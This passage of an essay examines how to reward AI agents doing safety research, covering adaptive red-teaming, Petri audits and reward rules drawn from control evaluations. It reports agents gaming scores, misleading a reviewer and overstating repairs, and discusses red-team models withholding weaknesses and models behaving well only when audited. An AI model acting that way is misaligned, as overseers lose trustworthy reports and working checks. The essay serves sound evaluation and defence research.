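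Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and a defence always stops nine of them but always fails against the tenth. The score uses three kinds chosen at random, and the held-out benchmark uses a fourth. There is a 60% chance that all four miss the weakness and the defence gets a perfect result on both. An attacker who studies the defence and finds the tenth kind succeeds every time. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks broke most of twelve defences that had looked nearly perfect, so the gap between a defence's measured performance and its performance against an adaptive attacker can be large in practice.

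### The Petri audit

The study's other test of generalisation, which used a tool called Petri, was closer to an adaptive attack. In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, converses with the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the least safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. For jailbreaks, the auditor was told to invent a new disguise for a harmful request instead of reusing a known one.

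In conversations of one, three and five turns, the winning methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure. This is better evidence than the methods' held-out scores, because the researchers used those scores, and not Petri, to choose the winner from the leading methods on each leaderboard.

The auditor could invent attacks and respond to the model's replies, but it lacked the affordances of a red team in a control evaluation. Its instructions described the failure to look for but not the training method meant to prevent it. It also had only a few turns per conversation, and did not have weeks to practise, compare results and build a better attack. A low Petri score shows that a capable model did not easily provoke the behaviour, which is useful but gives little information about H(d).

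Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two failures, with 100 three-turn conversations for each method.

| Place on the leaderboard | Petri score for deception | Petri score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

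Methods in the middle of the leaderboard did almost as well under audit as the winners. On prompt injection, the middle method's Petri score was 6.2 points better than the untrained model's, and the winner's was another 0.4 points better. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle method, and the small difference between them could be chance.

A growing shortfall would produce this pattern, because later gains on the benchmarks would no longer reflect gains in safety. Chen and colleagues list a similar explanation, that the benchmarks can induce only limited generalisation. But they also suggest that the small models may have reached their limit, or that safety was still improving, but too slowly for the test to detect. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to show which explanation is right.

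The lowest-ranked deception method on the leaderboard had a positive benchmark score, so by the agents' own measure it had made the model more honest. In the audit, however, the model did significantly worse with the training than without it.

In three larger experiments, Petri supplied the reward itself. In one of them, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Their best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The agents used only about 2,400 training examples.

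Once the agents optimise Petri scores, those scores are no longer an independent test. A model could learn to behave well only when a conversation looks like an audit, which would raise its score without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Chen and colleagues anticipated this and rejected methods that made the model more likely to show that it recognised a test. That helps only if the model reveals its suspicion.

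### Optimising a single benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, the researchers gave one team of agents a reward based only on Open-Prompt-Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two parts of Tensor Trust, which the team had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model had become worse on that part.

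However, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the researchers' usual held-out benchmark. If they had tested only on InjecAgent, they would have missed the method's failure on the other two. A single unseen test can agree with the reward by luck, particularly if both contain similar attacks.

In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, researchers gave three teams of eight agents one benchmark each. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total, and the researchers trained and scored 453 of them.

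| Benchmark that set the reward | Gap closed by the typical agent's best method |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |

Almost none of this carried over to the other scores. For each team's winner, the average change on the three scores it had not optimised was within 0.03 of zero, with one score rising and two falling. That average mixes resistance to attack with usefulness, because one of the three scores, as Chen and colleagues explain in a caption, is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers. Even so, a team that reported only its own benchmark could have announced a large gain in safety from a method that did little elsewhere.

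Refusal was again an easy way to score well. On HarmBench, the methods that failed the check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Some models answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the required 58%.

A wider set of benchmarks made a weak measure much more useful, as random starting points did in Wong's experiments. The researchers advise agents to optimise as many benchmarks as possible, because nobody could predict how well a single one would generalise. This is good advice for repairing known failures, but a larger collection of old attacks is still static.

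### Cheating and honest shortfalls

After the runs ended, a monitoring model read the record of every attempt, and a second model reviewed the ones it flagged. Together they found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a winning method.

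This rate is low, but it counts only the cheating the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might tamper with the scoring or choose its runs selectively.

Even if agents never cheated, a weak attack would still lead to rewards that are too high. Suppose an agent follows every rule and finds a training method that makes a model resist the three kinds of jailbreak in its benchmarks, but not a fourth kind, which the agent may not know exists. Its short paper would be accurate and its code would pass inspection. The agent would still earn a high reward for a defence that an adaptive attacker could break, and a monitor for dishonest behaviour would not catch the problem because the agent did nothing dishonest.

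## Writing attack strength into the reward

AI agents can do safety research on their own only where somebody can score their progress. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that automated red-teaming makes progress on control measurable. AI agents attack a defence, and testers count how often the attacks succeed.

The claim is true if a fall in the measured attack success rate reflects a fall in the real one. Suppose the measured rate drops from 20% to 12%. The defence has improved only if the measured rate's shortfall from the real one grew by less than 8 percentage points. That may be a fair assumption when comparing two defences designed by a company's staff. It is much less safe when an agent keeps the best-scoring of hundreds of defences, because its search can also widen the shortfall. Leike has a similar worry about models whose actions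 people can't understand, and expects work on them to feel like optimising a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

### A reward rule

Control evaluations already have rules that make attacks strong, and a developer could build those rules into the reward. The following example is invented and does not describe any company's practice.

1. The agent submits a defence d, and the evaluators freeze it.
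2. A separate red team gets a full description of the defence, including its code and any monitor instructions, and a stated budget c of time and computing power.
3. The red team hands over up to three attack policies. The evaluators run them on tasks that neither side has seen and record the highest success rate, Ĥ(d, c).
4. The evaluators measure the defence's usefulness, U(d).
5. The evaluators also give the red team copies of the defence with planted weaknesses, without saying which copies these are. If the red team finds too few, the defence earns nothing until a better red team has attacked it.

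If d₀ is the defence already in use and λ again sets how much usefulness a point of harm is worth, a defence that gets through step 5 earns:

reward(d) = max{0, λ[Ĥ(d₀, c) − Ĥ(d, c)] − [U(d₀) − U(d)]}

Suppose attacks succeed on 30% of tasks under the current defence and 18% under the new one, usefulness falls from 90 points to 86, and λ is 1. The new defence earns 12 − 4 = 8 points if the red team found, say, at least seven of ten planted weaknesses. If the red team found only five, the 18% is weak evidence that the defence works, so it earns nothing yet.

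The reward can't go below zero, because otherwise an agent with a poor defence would be better off if the red team failed the planted-weakness test. But this means bad submissions carry no penalty, so the agent can submit many and hope for a lucky score. The evaluators therefore need plenty of test tasks, and should repeat the test before rewarding an unusually good result.

Most of the rule comes from what control evaluations allow or forbid the red team to do.

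| Clause | Where it comes from | What the agent can no longer earn points for |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the defence first | An adaptive attacker moves second | Tuning the defence to a known attack |
| Give the red team a full description | The red team knows the safety measures | A defence that works only while it is secret |
| State the budget | The red team has a long time to plan | Surviving a brief or careless attack |
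| Use unseen tasks | The red team knows the kind of task but not the test inputs | Preparing for particular test tasks |
| Count the highest success rate | All copies of the AI follow the best plan available | Stopping most attacks but not the worst one |
| Subtract lost usefulness | Fair comparisons hold usefulness equal | Blocking nearly everything |
| Require the planted-weakness test | The red team should be at least as capable as the AI | Facing an incompetent red team |

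The last clause matches the control requirement it is based on least closely. Finding planted weaknesses shows that a red team has some ability, but falls far short of showing that it can outdo the AI it stands in for.

### What the attacks would cost

Training the roughly 1,600 methods in the leaderboard study by Chen and colleagues took about 800 hours, at half an hour each. The table shows what it would cost to attack every method, assuming one attacking agent with one GPU. It uses the price Wen and colleagues paid per agent, $22 an hour including computing and model use. Their hardware and models were different, so these are rough figures.

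| Assumed length of each attack | Total attack time | Compared with training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 267 hours | One third | $5,900 |
| 3 hours | 4,800 hours | 6 times | $106,000 |
| 24 hours | 38,400 hours | 48 times | $845,000 |
| 160 hours (20 working days) | 256,000 hours | 320 times | $5.6 million |

Planted weaknesses raise this cost a lot, because a red team that doesn't know which copies are weak has to attack all of them equally hard. With ten weakened copies of each defence, a three-hour attack becomes 33 hours of work, and the total rises from $106,000 to about $1.2 million. Evaluators could save money by planting weaknesses in only a sample of the defences. They could also let one result cover a group of close variants, since Chen's agents often extended each other's code.

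Human red teams cost more than AI agents. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while model use for an agent cost about $4 an hour. At $150 an hour, having a person attack each of 1,600 defences for eight hours would cost about $1.9 million.

A large AI company could afford most of these sums, but the delay may be harder to accept. If every attack took 24 hours, Chen's agents would get no scores on the first day of their 48-hour run, and scores for second-day submissions would arrive too late to use. More machines would let the company attack many defences at once, but would shorten each attack only if the red team could divide the work.

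### Screening with a cheap attack

An evaluator can save money by running a cheap attack on every defence and the strong attack only on those that score best. In this invented example, 1,600 equally useful candidate defences fall into three groups.

| Type of defence | Number | Success of the cheap attack | Success of the strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 32 | 10% | 15% |
| Brittle | 160 | 2% | 80% |
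| Ordinary | 1,408 | 50% | 60% |

If the company shortlists the 50 defences with the best scores under the weak attack, all 50 will be brittle. Testing them with the strong attack will correctly rule out every one, and the company may conclude that its agents found no good defences, although they found 32. A better strong attack wouldn't help, because the shortlist contains no good defences.

Screening would work reasonably well if the screening attack also succeeded only 2% of the time against sound defences. A shortlist of 50 would then contain about eight sound defences. Screening works less well when brittle defences score better than sound ones under the screening attack. The search makes this more likely because the agents see the screening scores first and can copy the code of the leading defences.

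Random audits avoid this problem. If the company runs the strong attack on 50 defences chosen at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one is sound. The sample will also contain about five brittle defences, which would show the company that a low score under the weaker attack can hide a serious weakness. A sensible compromise is to split the strong-attack budget between the leaders and randomly chosen defences.

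Audits can also change what agents earn. Suppose the current defence is an ordinary one and λ is 1. Judged by the cheap attack, a brittle defence earns 48 points and a sound one earns 40. Judged by the strong attack, the brittle one earns nothing and the sound one earns 45. If the company audits each defence with probability p and pays according to the strong attack when it does, the average rewards are:

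brittle: 48(1 − p)

sound: 40(1 − p) + 45p

The sound defence earns more on average once p exceeds 8/53, or about 15%. At that rate, the company would need roughly 240 strong attacks instead of 1,600. If it audited only 5%, the brittle defence would still earn more, 45.6 points against 40.25, unless each failed audit also carried a fine of at least 107 points.

These are averages, so they matter to an agent that learns from many rewards. They don't protect a company that deploys the top defence on a leaderboard, because that defence will probably be a brittle one that escaped an audit. The company therefore always has to test the top defence against the strong attack before deploying it. The agents must also be unable to predict which defences the company will audit.

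Another option is to delay part of the reward. The company stores every defence and attacks them all again when better attack methods appear, as one did for HAWK. It can then use a single new attack tool to test hundreds of old defences.

Delaying the score until later attacks are available suits a leaderboard but works poorly for reinforcement learning. On a leaderboard, the company can re-rank old entries, and the agents will see the new rankings before their next attempt. In reinforcement learning, a reward that arrives six months late would probably reach a model that the company has already replaced. Also, if the later attacks break every defence, they all earn the same reward, which no longer separates good work from bad.

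### AI systems as attackers

A company that wants 1,600 strong attacks, or even 240, will need AI systems to carry out most of them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 came from the published code of real research projects, and 24 were known defences rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. An AI agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images so that the defended classifier misclassified them. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

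| Attacking model | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 9 of 51 (18%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (22%) |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paper also gives a lower count of six real defences. The model that attacked better on the exercises did worse on real code, so a company that chose its red team by exercise results would have picked the wrong model.

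Many of the failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. This is a problem for a reward based on attacks, since an agent could earn reward by writing code that the red team can't get to run. The planted-weakness test should catch this, because a red team that can't run the code will miss the planted weaknesses too.

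The model use for the attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At those prices, attacking 1,600 defences would cost about $800 to $6,000, but the company would learn little from the failures.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and AI attackers have since improved a great deal. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best agent-designed algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 unseen harmful requests, and the best existing algorithm on 48%. In a prompt-injection test against a model trained to resist such attacks, algorithms that the agents had developed on other models had a 100% success rate, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after careful tuning.

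A developer relying on the existing algorithms would therefore have missed at least 32 percentage points of harm in the first case and 18 in the second. *Claudini* argues that no claim about a defence is credible until the defence has survived this kind of automated attack.

The results don't fully address Tramèr and colleagues' concern that an unusual defence may require an attack with a new goal. People chose the goal for each attack, and the agents improved the search for ways to achieve it, mostly by combining and tuning known methods. The algorithms also need access to the target model's internals, which a company's red team would have but a deployed AI might not.

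### What the red team wants

The red team is now an AI agent working for a reward, so it can go wrong in the same ways as the agent that designs the defences. One of the agents in *Claudini* began exploiting the system that scored it after it ran out of real improvements. Its practice score improved, but its attacks did no better on unseen targets.

How often this happens seems to depend on the kind of work. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks and counted how often the models earned credit by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the work. With ordinary instructions, they did so in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at tasks that asked for a specific piece of software. The study didn't measure red-teaming directly, but its results are a good reason to require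 the red team to submit a working attack policy that the evaluators run themselves, rather than a report on how strong the defence is.

A red-team model might also hold back on purpose. If it expects to work under the defence one day, or wants other copies of itself to do so, it has a reason to leave a weakness in place. The planted-weakness test offers little protection against this, because a model that can tell planted weaknesses from natural ones could report all ten planted ones and leave out an important natural one.

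Using several unrelated models makes it harder for one of them to hide a weakness by not reporting it. Suppose three models attack a defence, and each would find a certain weakness 60% of the time if it tried. If one withholds the weakness and the other two try to find it, there is still an 84% chance that at least one of them reports it (1 − 0.4²). A bonus for finding what the others missed would increase the reward a model loses by withholding a weakness. Three copies of the same model would give much less protection, because they may all have the same reason to withhold it.

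Even an honest red team can share the defender's blind spots. Suppose a defence could have 100 weaknesses and a model would think of 80 of them. If that model designs the defence, it will fix those 80. If a copy of the model then attacks, it will find nothing, and the measured harm will be zero even though 20 weaknesses remain. A different model that independently thinks of 80% of the weaknesses would find about 16 of those 20. Real models are not independent, since they learn from much the same text. In *Claudini*, the two best agents ran on models from different companies and still arrived at the same idea.

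Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, see an advantage in such similarity because a deployed AI that is the same model as the red team will tend to miss the same attacks, so the remaining weaknesses matter less. This is a fair point about a single generation of models, but the similarity gives no protection once the company deploys a newer model behind the old defence. A deployed AI may also come across information that the red team never had.

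Finally, payment can distort the red team's work. If the company pays for each successful attack, the red team can submit a hundred variants of one trivial attack. Paying according to the highest success rate removes that incentive, provided the evaluators check that each success causes real harm. Because the rule above compares a new defence with the old one, a red team that favoured the new defence could also attack the old one harder. The evaluators can prevent this by not telling the red team which defence is new.

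### Loops that improve both sides

Some researchers already train attackers and defenders together. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains three copies of a language model in turn: an attacker that rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender, a defender that answers them, and an evaluator that judges the answers. The defender loses a point for an unsafe answer, gets nothing for a plain refusal, and earns a point for an answer that is both safe and helpful.

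All three improved. With the largest model, the attacker's success rate against a separate 8-billion-parameter model rose from 22% to 68%. The success rate of attacks on the defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, and the defender's scores on reasoning tests barely changed. But the defender was tested on public benchmarks, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would resist adaptive attacks.

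The evaluator is another weak point. With 8 billion parameters, it classified only 64% of answers correctly after training, yet its classifications determined what the attacker and defender learned. The largest evaluator was right 98% of the time.

Tan and colleagues also trained an attacker without training the other two roles alongside it and without penalizing it for repeating itself. It succeeded 98.2% of the time against a weak model but only 0.2% of the time against a stronger one. (The 0.2% is from the paper's results table; the text gives 2.8%.) The attacker from the full method succeeded less often against the weak model (85.4%) but more often against the stronger one (6.6%). Training only on success against one target can therefore produce an attacker that succeeds often against that target but rarely against others.

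Zhong and colleagues built a loop that is closer to the proposed rule, though for a different purpose. Many benchmarks for AI agents use an automatic checker to decide whether the agent completed a task. In 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%), leading models could satisfy the checker without doing the work. In the loop, a "hacker" model looks for ways to do this, a "fixer" changes the checker to block them, and a "solver" confirms that honest solutions still pass. The checker corresponds to the defence, and the solver ensures that it remains useful.

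The researchers also varied what the hacker knew. The table gives results for KernelBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, including attacks by two models stronger than the one in the loop.

| How the researchers hardened the checker | Publicly reported tricks that work | Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro that work | Attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 62% | 76% | 61% |
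| Hacker could not read the checker's code | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Hacker could read the code | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Hacker could read the code, and fixers shared repairs between tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is direct evidence for giving the red team a full description. Without the code, the hacker ran out of ideas after two rounds, and the loop then treated the checker as robust even though it was no better than before against Claude Opus 4.7. When the hacker had the code, even a fairly weak model found enough flaws for the loop to stop much stronger models that could not read the code.

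The zeros are less impressive than they look because Zhong and colleagues used static attacks, generating the KernelBench test attacks once and replaying them against every version of the checker. The measured rate had been zero since round 8, but the informed hacker inside the full loop was still finding new tricks when the run stopped after 14 rounds, so the worst possible harm was clearly above zero.

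The same experiment shows why the reward has to subtract lost usefulness. To save effort, the researchers replaced the solver on KernelBench with a single reference solution. The final checker blocked every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution that the two stronger models wrote. Those rejections went undetected because the reference solution didn't use the standard method that the new rules blocked. After the fixer relaxed the rules, the checker accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked all the test attacks.

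On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of tasks, the loop used a proper solver and the gains were smaller. The success rate of attacks by the stronger model fell from 39% to 17%, and that of attacks based on tricks people had found fell from 50% to 39%. The share of honest solutions that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. The proposed rule counts the highest attack success rate, so it would use the drop from 50% to 39%. With λ at 1, the reward would be zero, because the 11 points of harm prevented equal the 11 points of usefulness lost. If the rule counted only the stronger model's attacks, the reward would be 22 − 11 = 11 points.

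In software repair too, testing a fix only against the attack that prompted it can miss other attacks that still work. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair vulnerable programs, including some with flaws that were not yet public. They looked at 524 periods in which the original attack no longer worked and the code did not change. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other attack succeeded. Some of these periods came in the middle of a repair, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished repairs.

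In another part of the study, the attacker could read each repair before responding, as the proposed rule would allow. It won 115 of 117 rounds, but those wins included rounds where the repair didn't compile or broke the program. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many wins came from successful new attacks. A reward that counted wins this way would credit a red team for the defender's programming mistakes.

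The repairing agents also judged their own work poorly. In 12 records from the non-public programs, the agent claimed a complete repair, but nine of these earned less than full marks. An automated safety researcher should therefore play no part in deciding whether its defence passed.

### Research without an attacker

A stronger red team can improve the reward only if the research has something to attack, such as a control measure, a jailbreak defence or a monitor. Much safety research has no such target, including work on what a network's internal activity means, how training in one situation affects behaviour in another, and whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe.

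Some of this research has a good score anyway, such as the share of the performance gap that a weak-to-strong method closes. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is now designing scores that agents can optimise without overfitting. For areas without a good score, Leike suggests writing a detailed marking scheme, letting agents optimise it and revising it until it is hard to exploit. He also suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. But he acknowledges that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress.

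Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such tasks could make automated safety research dangerous even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Agents trained on human approval will learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice. The agents' mistakes may also differ from human ones, and the agents may produce more work than anyone can check. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but an error in alignment might come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

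One of their main examples is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is not scheming. Each paper would have reached this result half the time if the model were scheming, and every time if it weren't. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, even though no paper contains a mistake of its own. The numbers are invented, but the shared assumption comes from Bowkis and colleagues. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

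Chen and colleagues reply that their work avoids the danger because they use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, to determine whether a repair worked. This is true of the scoring, but somebody still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and that is the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

Automated red-teaming also has this problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that it involves many small decisions, such as which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did. The proposed reward rule leaves several of these to the evaluators, who choose the tasks, define harm and decide which weaknesses to plant. If agents make those choices too, a strong attack may test the wrong thing.

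Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for work that people can't judge reliably. One is to train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, but nobody can confirm that it did without judging the harder task. The other is to divide a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Current methods for doing this have no good way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are related, as they are in the ten papers.

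They also suggest giving this research a kind of attacker. A red team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team would try to find the errors with AI help. The experiment would be a positive control for reviewers, although honest mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones.
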